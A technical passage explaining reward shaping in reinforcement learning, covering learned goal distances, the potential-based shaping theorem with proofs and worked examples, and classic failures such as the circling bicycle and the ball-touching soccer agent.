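Steccanella and colleagues tested the distances in mazes, using a simple planner that tried random sequences of actions in the true simulator. In a giant maze, where the recordings were short fragments that the method had to join up, the planner reached its goal 99 per cent of the time with MadDist, 95 per cent with QRL and 58 per cent with the 2022 undirected method. For a four-legged robot whose recordings came from random behaviour, the success rates were 80, 49 and 19 per cent respectively.

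Using a directed distance does not alone explain the improvement. When the researchers put a directed distance into the 2022 method and kept its original training objective, the success rate fell to 22 per cent in the giant maze and 5 per cent for the robot. The tests measure how well the distances guide a planner, which is not quite the same as how well they would work as a shaping term.

QRL applies its limit only to moves that occur in the recordings and has to generalise to all others. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, supply more information about what the agent can do. A car cannot slide sideways, for example, but it can end up further to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. Their method, ReQRL, therefore estimates all the changes of position δ that the agent could make in k steps.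 Like QRL, it makes the average distance as large as possible, but under two conditions:

- away from walls, the largest value of −∇d · δ is 1
- at a wall, ν · ∇d ≥ 0.

Here ∇d is the gradient of the distance to the goal, which points where that distance rises fastest, and ν points into the wall. The first condition makes the best possible progress in k steps equal to one unit of distance. The second prevents the distance from falling toward the wall, a condition the straight-line distance violates in the grid example.

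For a simulated humanoid in a large maze, again with fragmentary recordings, ReQRL succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and QRL in 3 per cent. For a car in a giant maze, ReQRL succeeded in 60 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the next-best method. But with a four-legged robot and exploratory recordings from a large maze, it reached 83 per cent, while a method that plans over a graph of recorded states reached 92 per cent. ReQRL used the distance to train the agent directly, so these tests, like those of MadDist, did not use it as a shaping term.

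Random transitions are a problem for all these methods. The minimum action distance counts any transition with nonzero probability. If walking into the wall carried the agent through to the goal once in a thousand attempts, the minimum action distance at the start would be 1. Steccanella and Jonsson accept that their measure may be uninformative in highly random environments. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), methods that fit directed distances over several steps at once handle long routes better, but can be sensitive to cases where the true costs do not form a quasimetric.

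### Asking a pretrained model which state is closer

For tasks such as opening a drawer, the designer may have camera images and a sentence describing the goal, but no useful coordinates. The designer can use a model such as CLIP, which turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to reward the agent when the image becomes more similar to the sentence. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe such rewards as very noisy and often poorly aligned with the intended reward.

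Their own method, VLM-PBRS, asks an easier question. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives two images and the goal description and answers which image is closer to the goal. A second, smaller network learns to give each image a score r that fits these answers. It assumes that the model prefers image i to image j with probability

P = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)),

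and training minimises −log P for the preferred image, averaged over all the answers. A lead of 1 in the score corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The potential of a state is 0.9/(1 + e⁻ʳ), or zero when the episode has ended. It therefore stays below 1, the reward for reaching the goal.

The potential changes as the agent learns. At regular intervals, the vision-language model labels 20 new pairs of images from the agent's experience, the scoring network trains on them, and the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience. Bahrpeyma points out that the classical guarantee for shaping covers only fixed potentials. Müller and Kudenko therefore rely on a later extension of it.

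The answers were often wrong. Müller and Kudenko checked them against the true distance between the object and its target position, using the distance between gripper and object to break ties. Accuracy ranged from 75 per cent for opening a microwave to 48 per cent for opening a drawer. On the drawer task, always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5 per cent. The model they used for the drawer and three similar tasks chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, although they showed it every pair in both orders.

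Even so, agents trained with VLM-PBRS learned faster than agents with only the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on the two where the VLM's answers were no better than chance. Another method, which adds the learned score directly to the reward, interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks. These results suggest that a poor distance measure does less harm as a potential than as a direct reward.

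Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a simulated judge of fixed accuracy on a door-opening task. Learning became faster once the judge was right at least 60 per cent of the time. But even agents with a judge that was always wrong ended up outperforming those with only the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping term makes exploration more efficient even when it points away from the goal. If so, faster learning with VLM-PBRS is not in itself evidence that the model can judge distance.

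Judgements can be much more accurate when the agent works through text. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models two records of partly completed household or science tasks and asked which showed more progress. Seven models averaged 92.5 per cent accuracy without training for this task. Accuracy fell to 74.7 per cent when the models had to place a record on a scale of milestones, compared with 15 to 20 per cent expected from guessing. For the household tasks, the researchers left out nearly tied pairs, which are common in shaping because it rewards the difference between one state and the next.

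Zhao and colleagues then used the milestone scale to train language-model agents. Success rates were 3 to 8 percentage points higher than with training on the final outcome alone, in all six combinations of agent and environment. The milestones for each task came from one successful expert run, so the method needs a person or agent that can already do the task. The scale also measures progress made rather than distance remaining. An agent that reaches five of six milestones and then destroys an object it needs for the sixth has made progress but can no longer reach the goal.

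### Errors in the measure itself

Even an accurate distance can reward the wrong behaviour if the goal state includes conditions the task does not require. In CartPole, one of the tasks on which Steccanella and Jonsson's term did not help, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The task rewards only balancing the pole, wherever the cart is, but they set the goal as a single state in which the pole is upright and the cart is motionless at the centre of the track. Their term did no harm because they used it as a potential, but a direct reward for closeness to that state would also have rewarded the agent for centring the cart.

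Images make it harder to choose the right feature. Müller and Kudenko describe two states of a robot arm opening a door. In one, the door is further open but the arm has lost its grip, and in the other, the grip is firm but the door has moved less. Which state is closer to the goal depends on whether the designer cares more about control of the door or its position. A single fixed camera may also not show the difference, because a flat image loses depth.

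Learned distances are least reliable in places the agent has not been. When Hlynsson and Wiskott trained their predictor on states up to 64 steps before the goal, it wrongly gave high values to a corner of the other room. They suspect that it did worse than the raw predictor in the four-room test because it drew agents into corners. Methods that push states apart, such as QRL and MadDist, can instead make a reachable goal appear very remote. If no recording includes the way round the wall, nothing in the data limits the estimated distance.

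Collecting better recordings can be as hard as the original task. In MountainCar, a car that moves at random stays in the valley, so its recordings never include the hilltop. Steccanella and Jonsson avoided this by using runs from agents that were already learning the task, but a designer with a very sparse reward may not have such runs. VLM-PBRS reduces the problem by labelling new images as the agent explores, but it cannot label a state before the agent has reached it.

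A perfect step distance can also leave out harm done on the way. Steccanella and colleagues included a grid world called CliffWalking, in which an agent that falls off a cliff goes back to the start and the episode continues. The minimum action distance counts the fall as an ordinary step, so the shortest way back to the start is over the edge, and if the start were the goal, a distance term would reward the agent for jumping.

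Contact with walls is a milder case. In one of Yamada and colleagues' giant mazes, the humanoid touched a wall in 27 per cent of time steps when trained with QRL and in 7 per cent with ReQRL. This may be because ReQRL has better information about where the walls are. Neither method penalizes collisions, so a route that scrapes along a wall counts as no longer than a clear one with the same number of steps.

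Steccanella and Jonsson suggest combining distances, for example by rewarding the agent for approaching the goal while staying far from forbidden states. Another option is to count a harmful step as several steps. Suppose the ten-step route round the wall goes through a cell containing a vase, and a 16-step route avoids it. If the designer counts the step that breaks the vase as 20 steps, the first route has a length of 29 and the second 16, so the detour is now shorter. The designer has to supply the figure of 20, because recordings of the agent's moves don't show how much the vase matters.

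## Adding distance without changing which policy is best

Once the designer can measure distance, they still have to turn it into a reward. One way of doing so comes with a guarantee. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s), usually minus the distance to the goal, and rewards each move from s to s′ with

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best under R + F exactly when it is best under R alone. This holds for any potential, even a very inaccurate one, so a designer can use a rough estimate of the distance without changing which policy is best. For the same reason, adding F cannot fix a reward whose best policy is the wrong one.

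### Two proofs of the theorem

The shorter proof adds up F along a path. Suppose the agent starts in state s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and is in state z after T moves. With discounting, the shaping rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same cancellation happens at every later state, so only the two ends remain:

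γᵀΦ(z) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer removes this term by giving the final state a potential of zero. In both cases, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy. That number depends only on the starting state, so it cannot change how the policies rank.

Looping therefore never earns a higher discounted total from F than any other behaviour. Single moves within a loop can earn a large shaping reward, but the discounted total is still −Φ(s₀). Bahrpeyma warns against the stronger claim that a loop earns no shaping reward at all.

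The other proof uses Q-values. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E averages over chance outcomes and max picks the best next action a′. The proof has three steps.

1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides.
2. On the right, add γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtract Φ(s′) inside the maximum. The two changes cancel, and the right-hand side becomes E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
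3. Write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation now reads Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].

The last line is the Bellman equation for a task with reward R + F, so Q̂ gives the optimal Q-values of the shaped task. They differ from the original task's by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s, so the best action in each state stays the same.

Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the gap between a near-optimal policy and the best one does not change. Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward.

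The second proof also suggests that the ideal potential Φ(s) is the best return obtainable from s. With this potential, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero. The average shaped reward is then zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so the agent has to look only one move ahead. A designer who knew this function would already have solved the task, but a distance can approximate it.

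### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Any other change to the reward may then alter the best policy, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

For example, suppose an agent in a corridor can step forward or wait. Every move earns −1, reaching the end earns 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward does no harm, because going forward was already best and the agent cannot step back. If it could, a step forward would earn 2 and a step back −1, so the agent could gain 1 per round trip without limit. Subtracting 3 for each step back would make the shaping reward a difference of potentials, and a round trip would again earn −2, as it did before shaping.

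A designer who knows the environment therefore has more options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task. Other researchers have found safe terms that are not differences of potentials. For example, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's value estimates to correct a bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better. According to Bahrpeyma, this method kept the benefit of an exploration bonus in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

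### The six cells with a potential

In the row of six cells, let Φ be minus the number of cells to cell 5, except that it is zero at both ends because the episode stops there. Cells 1 to 4 then have potentials of −4, −3, −2 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the first step right from cell 1 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and the next three earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1. Stepping back from cell 2 to cell 1 earns −0.6. Shaping raises every return from cell 1 by 4.

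| Behaviour | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to cell 5 | 3.187 | 7.187 |
| Go back once to revisit cell 2, then walk to cell 5 | 3.581 | 7.581 |
| Shuttle between cells 1 and 2 forever | 5.263 | 9.263 |
| Step into cell 0 | −1 | 3 |

The loop still beats the direct walk by 2.076, and a larger weight does not change this. Multiplying the potential by 100 raises every return by 400, so the gap stays the same. Removing the faulty reward for entering cell 2 produces the intended order, with shaped returns of 6.187 for the direct walk, 4 for the endless loop and 3 for cell 0.

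The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent with limited training may not find. Suppose an agent in cell 2 has learned only the immediate reward for each move. A step right earns 1.2 and a step left earns −0.6, so it goes right, and it continues right for the same reason until it reaches cell 5. With more training the agent would discover the loop, but a designer who saw only this early behavior might conclude that the distance term had repaired the reward.

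Shaping can also make an agent worse when training is limited. In cell 1, stepping into cell 0 immediately earns −1 + 4 = 3, while stepping right earns 1 + 1.3 = 2.3. An agent that tries each move once and then repeats the one that earned more will end every episode in cell 0. Without shaping, the same agent would compare −1 with 1 and go right.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyzes a similar case, in which an agent crosses a grid containing lava that ends the episode. The potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. When the agent has half the distance left, stepping into the lava earns 0.5 in shaping reward, while a step forward earns at most 0.12. The total shaping reward over an episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes.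 The agent can't use that difference until it learns to look beyond the next move.

### The gridworld experiments of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested distance potentials on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent chose one of four directions at each step. It moved as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of -1 and there was no discounting, so the best return from any state was minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

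The potential was an estimate of that return. Random slips cancel out on average in open space, so an agent that heads for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per step. The researchers therefore used

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8,

which gives a state eight cells away a potential of −10. They also tried 0.5Φ₀, which halves every estimate. Both potentials sped up learning, with the greater gain at full strength. The half-strength result is the more useful one for a designer, who will seldom have so accurate an estimate.

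In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags it already had, since its position alone would not have shown how much work was left. The potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps the task takes. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next target. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag, but it doesn't change between flags. Even this coarse measure of progress helped, as did a more finely tuned version.

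These tasks suited the method because each step carried a penalty of 1, which made a distance in steps almost the same as the value the agent had to learn, and because there was no wall between the agent and the goal.

### Shaping as a better first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained where the speed-up comes from. His proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After a move from s to s′ that earns r, the algorithm changes the entry for that state and action by

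α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate. He compared two learners. The first starts with any table and receives the shaping term. The second starts with the same table plus Φ(s) in every entry for state s, and receives no shaping. If both have the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount. The potentials that reach the first learner through F are already in the second learner's table. The gap between the tables therefore stays at Φ(s) for good.

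Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. One example is taking the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random action otherwise. Under any such rule, the two learners behave identically. In the six-cell row, suppose α = 1 and the shaped learner starts at zero. After trying both moves from cell 1 once, it estimates 3 for left and 2.3 for right. The unshaped learner, which starts from the potentials, estimates −1 for left and 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7 for right. For both learners, the estimate for left is 0.7 higher.

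A fixed potential therefore acts as a first guess about the value of each state. A good guess saves the agent much exploration, but a bad one takes time to unlearn. Wiewiora warns that guesses below the true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. In deterministic environments, guesses that are too high keep the growth polynomial, because the agent keeps trying what it has not yet tested. In the 1999 gridworld, the negative of the distance was close to the true value. In the six-cell row without the reward at cell 2, the potential of cell 1 is −4, far below its true value of 2.187.

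In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested how the starting Q-values and a constant added to the potential affect learning. Their agent crossed a grid for a reward of 1 at the goal, with no obstacles to make distance misleading. The potential was based on Manhattan distance and scaled to run from 0 to 1. They started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1 and tried various constants with each. For each starting value, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the constant that matched it. With the other constants, performance did not improve in that time, although the policy-invariance theorem applied to all of them.

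They also derived limits for the potential. If the Q-values start at zero and the only reward is at the goal, the potential should lie between zero and the goal reward, so that reaching the goal still looks attractive and ending the episode anywhere else does not. In the six-cell row, a measure of closeness satisfies this, with values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for cells 1 to 4 and zero at both ends. Each step right from cells 1 to 3 now earns a shaping reward between 0.3 and 0.4, each step left earns a negative one, and entering cell 0 earns −1.5 in all. Entering cell 5 still earns 3 − 2 = 1. Every return from cell 1 falls by 0.5, so their ranking is unchanged, but what the agent learns early on no longer leads it into cell 0.

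Even a potential that measures closeness can penalize progress if it rises too little at each step. With γ = 0.95, an agent in a state with a potential of 0.8 must raise it by more than 0.042 to receive a positive shaping reward. A smaller increase produces a negative reward because discounting reduces the new potential by more than the agent gained.

### What happens when an episode ends

The path proof left a remainder, γᵀΦ(z), where z is the state in which the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that leaving this term in can change which policy is best. For example, an agent in a state with a potential of zero has two actions that end the episode. The first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and leads to a state with a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are then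 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first action has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

A non-zero potential at the end acts as an extra reward for ending there, so it changes the task. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the last move, but that also fails because the states just before the two endings can differ in potential in the same way. Setting the final state's potential, Φ(z), to zero works because it takes back the potential the agent has built up on the way.

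The potential must be zero in any state where an episode stops, including when the agent runs out of time. The same state can therefore have a potential of zero when the episode ends there and its usual potential when the agent passes through. Many programs stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps, so a designer can easily overlook this case.

Applying the rule at a time limit can interfere with learning. In a second version of their grid task, Müller and Kudenko gave the agent a reward of −1 for every step. With γ = 0.95 and Q-values starting at zero, the matching constant lowers every potential by 20 except those of final states, so the agent receives a bonus of about 20 wherever an episode ends. In some runs the agent learned very quickly. In others it kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had happened to run out of time, and never learned the route within the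 training budget.

A designer can instead keep the usual potential at the time limit and accept a remainder. In the lava grid, episodes stop after 324 steps, so with γ = 0.99 the remainder is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4 per cent, of the largest potential. That is small enough to ignore in many tasks, but with a limit of 20 steps the remainder could be as much as 82 per cent.

### Potentials that change during training

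Many of the learned distances in the previous section improve as the agent gathers experience, so their potentials change. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to this case. If Φₜ is the potential at time t, the term becomes

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

When the agent arrives at s′, it receives the potential that s′ has at that moment. The same number is subtracted on its next move, even if the designer has since revised the potential. These terms therefore still cancel, and the shaping adds −Φ₀(s₀) to every return. Shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the starting Q-values, because changes to the potential introduce new guesses during learning.

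Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to use this result to make any expert advice safe to add. The expert supplied an arbitrary reward, such as 1 for every move right or down in a grid, and their method learned a potential from it during training. The potential depended on both states and actions. They argued that starting it at zero left the best policy unchanged.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. After an agent chooses an action at time t, the shaping rewards that follow add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time. By then the potential is no longer zero and differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. The original experiments had used only good advice, which hid the problem. A corrected version of the method did not change which policy was best, but it no longer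 sped up learning. They proposed leaving the reward alone and biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, with a bias that fades to zero. In their tests, this helped when the advice was good and did no lasting harm when it was bad.

### Stored experience, learned critics and rescaled rewards

The proofs describe a task and its rewards but leave out several parts of a modern training program. One is the replay buffer, which stores past moves so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly. If the potential has changed since a move was made, the programmer has to choose which version to use. Bahrpeyma distinguishes three options.

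- The program can keep both potentials from the time of the move. The cancellation still works along the original path, but the agent trains on a mixture of rewards from many versions of the potential.
- It can recalculate both potentials with the current version. Each version is then an ordinary fixed potential with the right best policy, but the agent's estimates have to follow every revision.
- It can recalculate the potential on arrival and leave the old one on departure. This breaks the cancellation, and the guarantee no longer applies.

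Suppose a state's potential has risen from −3 to −2, and γ is 0.9. With the third choice, passing through the state adds −1.8 on arrival and 2.7 on departure, a net gain of 0.9 that an agent could collect repeatedly by looping.

Bahrpeyma could not tell from the description of VLM-PBRS, the vision-language method, whether it recalculates both potentials, so he could not verify that the guarantee applies to it. If it recalculates both, the correct policy is best under every version of its reward, and the remaining risk is slow or unstable learning. He suggests revising a potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, though this wastes experience. He found no controlled study comparing these choices.

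A critic is the part of a learning system that estimates returns. Some methods use the critic's estimates as the potential, so the critic learns from a reward that depends on its own output. Researchers have analysed this feedback for critics that store their values in a table. Bahrpeyma notes that the usual theorems do not cover it when the critic is a neural network that learns partly from its own predictions.

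Many programs also rescale rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range. Rescaling the sum of R and F can change how strongly each influences learning, so he suggests recording the two separately.

### A running robot

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids and other small tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tried it on a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run at commanded speeds by moving ten leg joints. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and effort. They added three common shaping terms, which measured how close the robot was to having an upright torso, a body 0.60 metres off the ground, and straight, symmetrical legs. At every step, the robot received as a reward either this closeness (the direct form) or the change in closeness (the potential-based form).

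The researchers trained ten robots with each form of shaping and ten with the basic reward alone, and scored all of them on the basic reward. The potential-based robots learned only slightly faster and finished with only slightly higher scores. Their results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping.

The difference was clearest when the researchers varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Robots trained with potential-based shaping performed much the same throughout. When the terms were added directly to the reward with large weights, the robots pursued the preferred posture at the expense of running. The term for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

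The unshaped robots often ran with their legs turned inwards and fell in fast turns. They probably adopted this stance because it made them more stable early in training, and then never abandoned it. Both forms of shaping corrected this. A shaping term can therefore improve the policy that training finds, even if it doesn't change which policy is best.

The guarantee did not fully apply to the robots. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so Jeon and colleagues left it out and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the proper term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). Their discount factor was 0.99, so the robots in effect also received the direct reward at a hundredth of its strength, which is a small departure from the theorem.

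Potential-based shaping makes the weight easy to tune, but the height term shows that it may not hold the robot to a target. With a target of 0.60 metres, the directly shaped robots ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, while the potential-based robots settled at 0.639 metres. The difference is acceptable if the target was only meant to help the robots learn to run, but if the designer needed them to stay at that height, for example to fit under a low ceiling, only direct shaping achieved it.

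## Adding distance to change which policy is best

When the best policy under the existing reward is wrong, the designer needs a distance term that can change which policy is best, which rules out potential-based shaping. The simplest choice is to penalize the agent for its distance from the goal after every step. No theorem guarantees that this will produce the intended policy. A penalty that is too small leaves the best policy unchanged, and one that is too large can make the agent give up on the task. In small tasks, the designer can work out beforehand which penalty weights will work.

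### Solving for the weight

Write R_b for the return that a behaviour b earns from the existing reward, and D_b for the discounted sum of its distances from the goal. If the designer charges λ for each unit of distance, the new return is

G_b = R_b − λD_b.

This is a straight line in λ, so finding good weights means finding where lines cross.

1. Describe the intended behaviour and every rival that might beat it, including ways to escape the new charge, such as ending the episode early.
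2. Work out R_b and D_b for each behaviour.
3. For each rival, find the weight at which its return equals that of the intended behaviour. If the rival has the larger total distance, λ must be above this value. If it has the smaller total distance, λ must be below it.
4. Keep the weights that meet all these limits. If none do, this term cannot repair the reward at any weight.

In the six-cell row, the distance is the number of cells to cell 5. Suppose the designer subtracts λ times this distance from the reward after each step, except a step that ends the episode. The agent can go left or right in each of the four middle cells, which gives 16 deterministic policies, but from cell 1 these produce only five different behaviours. At least one of the 16 policies is always optimal, so comparing the five behaviours is enough to find the best.

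| Behaviour from cell 1 | Return with the charge |
|---|---|
| Walk straight to cell 5 | 3.187 − 5.61λ |
| Shuttle between cells 1 and 2 forever | 5.263 − 34.74λ |
| Shuttle between cells 2 and 3 forever | 5.263 − 25.26λ |
| Shuttle between cells 3 and 4 forever | 1 − 16.74λ |
| Step into cell 0 | −1 |

The first three steps of the direct walk end 3, 2 and 1 cells from the goal, so D is 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61. The loop between cells 2 and 3 alternates between distances of 3 and 2, so its D is (3 + 0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.81) = 25.26. Without the charge, this loop earned the same as the one between cells 1 and 2, but now it earns more because it stays closer to the goal.

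The walk to the goal has a higher return than this loop when 3.187 − 5.61λ > 5.263 − 25.26λ, so the weight λ must be above about 0.106. It has a higher return than stepping into cell 0 when 3.187 − 5.61λ > −1, so λ must be below about 0.746. The agent loops if λ is below this range and steps into cell 0 if λ is above it. In the second case, the distance penalty along the way to the goal brings the walk's return below −1.

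The best weight is well inside the range, because near either end a small error in the measured distance could give another policy a higher return than the walk. At λ = 0.25, the walk returns 1.78, the loop returns −1.05 and cell 0 returns −1. The walk's lead at this weight is close to its maximum.

The weight has an upper limit because ending the episode also ends the distance penalty. A designer can raise this limit by increasing the penalty for the bad ending. If the penalty for stepping into cell 0 were 10 instead of 1, any weight up to about 2.35 would work. The limit also depends on where the agent starts. From cell 2, ending the episode in cell 0 is never better than walking to the goal, because the agent would first be penalized for going back through cell 1.

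The range of weights that work depends on the task. With γ = 0.99 it runs from 0.190 to 0.824, so a weight of 0.15, which works at the original discount factor, is now too small. A longer row shrinks the range, because the agent collects more charges on the walk and gets the final reward later. With 14 cells and the same rewards, λ has to be between 0.058 and 0.061. With 15 cells or more, no weight works, because as λ increases, quitting becomes better than walking before looping becomes worse than walking. The designer then has to change something else, such as the penalty for cell 0.

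A designer who records R_b and D_b separately for each test run can calculate that run's return at any λ without repeating the run. The resulting range of λ accounts only for the recorded behaviours. Nobody can list every behaviour in a large task, so an agent trained with the new weight may find one that was not recorded.

### Paying for progress

Instead of penalizing distance, a designer might reward progress by giving the agent a bonus β for every step that brings it nearer to cell 5, with no penalty for stepping away. The direct walk collects four bonuses, worth β(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 3.44β. The loop between cells 2 and 3 collects one on first entering cell 2 and another on every entry to cell 3, worth 5.74β in total. The loop was already ahead by 2.076, and the bonus adds 2.30β to its lead, so no value of β makes the direct walk better. If β is above 10, the agent moves its loop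 to cells 3 and 4, next to the goal.

The same bonus can make the wrong policy best even when the original reward is correct. Without the reward for entering cell 2, walking to the goal has a return of 2.187 + 3.44β, and looping between cells 3 and 4 has a return of 6.16β. When β is above about 0.80, looping has the higher return, so the agent never reaches the goal.

Subtracting β from the reward for each step away from the goal removes the net gain from going back and forth. In the original row, with the faulty reward still in place, the walk is the best policy for any β above about 1.06. There is no upper limit, because stepping into cell 0 counts as moving away from the goal.

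This symmetrical term can change the best policy only because it leaves out γ, as the shaping term for the running robot did. Leaving out γ has the same effect as adding a penalty of (1 − γ)β for each cell of distance, which here is 0.1β. The threshold of 1.06 for β is therefore the earlier limit of 0.106 divided by 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is only 0.01β per cell, and β has to exceed 19.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

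Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle shows the practical effect of a one-sided bonus. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article about teaching a computer to cycle, Randløv (1998) describes the balancing stage. The agent could turn the handlebars and lean, and its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. It fell about 500 times, on average, before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. This reward gave the agent no reason to ride in any particular direction.

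Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A simple term of this kind is

F = c × max(0, d − d′),

where d and d′ are the distances to the goal before and after a move and c is a positive number. A full circle of radius r brings the bicycle 2r nearer during one half of the lap and takes it 2r further away during the other half, for which it pays nothing. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the circle has a radius of 50 metres. Ignoring discounting, ten laps earn as much from F as riding the whole way to the goal, and the bicycle can keep going round.

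Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, says instead that the designers added a reward for balancing, which could build up until it outweighed the reward for arriving, especially if turning towards the goal risked a fall. Randløv and Alstrøm, whose account is first-hand, blame the reward for progress. The two explanations call for different fixes. Reducing the weight of an oversized balancing reward might be enough, whereas a one-sided progress reward needs a matching penalty for moving away from the goal.

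### The soccer player that would not shoot

Ng and colleagues cite another such failure, in which a soccer agent received a reward for touching the ball. As Parr describes it, the agent "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it continually and never trying to score.

A rough calculation shows how small the reward for a touch would have to be for the agent to prefer scoring. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, each touch is worth b, and γ is 0.99. An agent that touches the ball on every second step earns b/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50b. Scoring 50 steps from now is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If we ignore any touches on the way to the goal, b has to be below about 0.012. Even a touch worth a fiftieth of a goal would therefore keep the agent beside the ball.

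In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) developed a soccer team with genetic programming rather than reinforcement learning. Genetic programming breeds new programs from the ones that score best. They scored each game on a list of objectives, from getting nearer to the ball, through kicking it and keeping it out of the team's own half, up to scoring goals and winning. They scaled the scores so that each objective mattered more than all the lesser ones combined. Getting nearer to the ball counted in thousandths of a point and kicking in hundredths, while a win was 20 points better than a draw.

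The lesser scores guided teams that could not yet play, but had no noticeable effect once a team had learned to score goals. At the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition, the team won one game, lost one and drew one, and finished in the middle of the rankings.

This rule suits scores that have a maximum for the whole game, such as those for approaching and kicking the ball. A reward for every touch has no such maximum, so even if each touch earns a hundredth of the reward for a goal, a hundred touches are worth as much as a goal. The rule also assumes that the most important item on the list is correct. In the six-cell row, the existing reward is wrong, and the agent keeps looping if the distance term is too weak to outweigh it.

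### The upside-down brick

The flipped Lego brick comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), by Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produced one. They therefore rewarded it at every step according to its progress.

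| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| First brick lifted | 0.25 + 0.25c₂ |
| Fingers at the first brick | 0.125 |
| Anything else | 0.125c₁ |

Here c₁ and c₂ measure closeness, using the formula

c = 1 − tanh²(w × distance).

Closeness is 1 when the distance is zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by w. c₁ uses the distance from the fingers to the first brick, and c₂ uses the distance from the first brick to its target position on top of the second.

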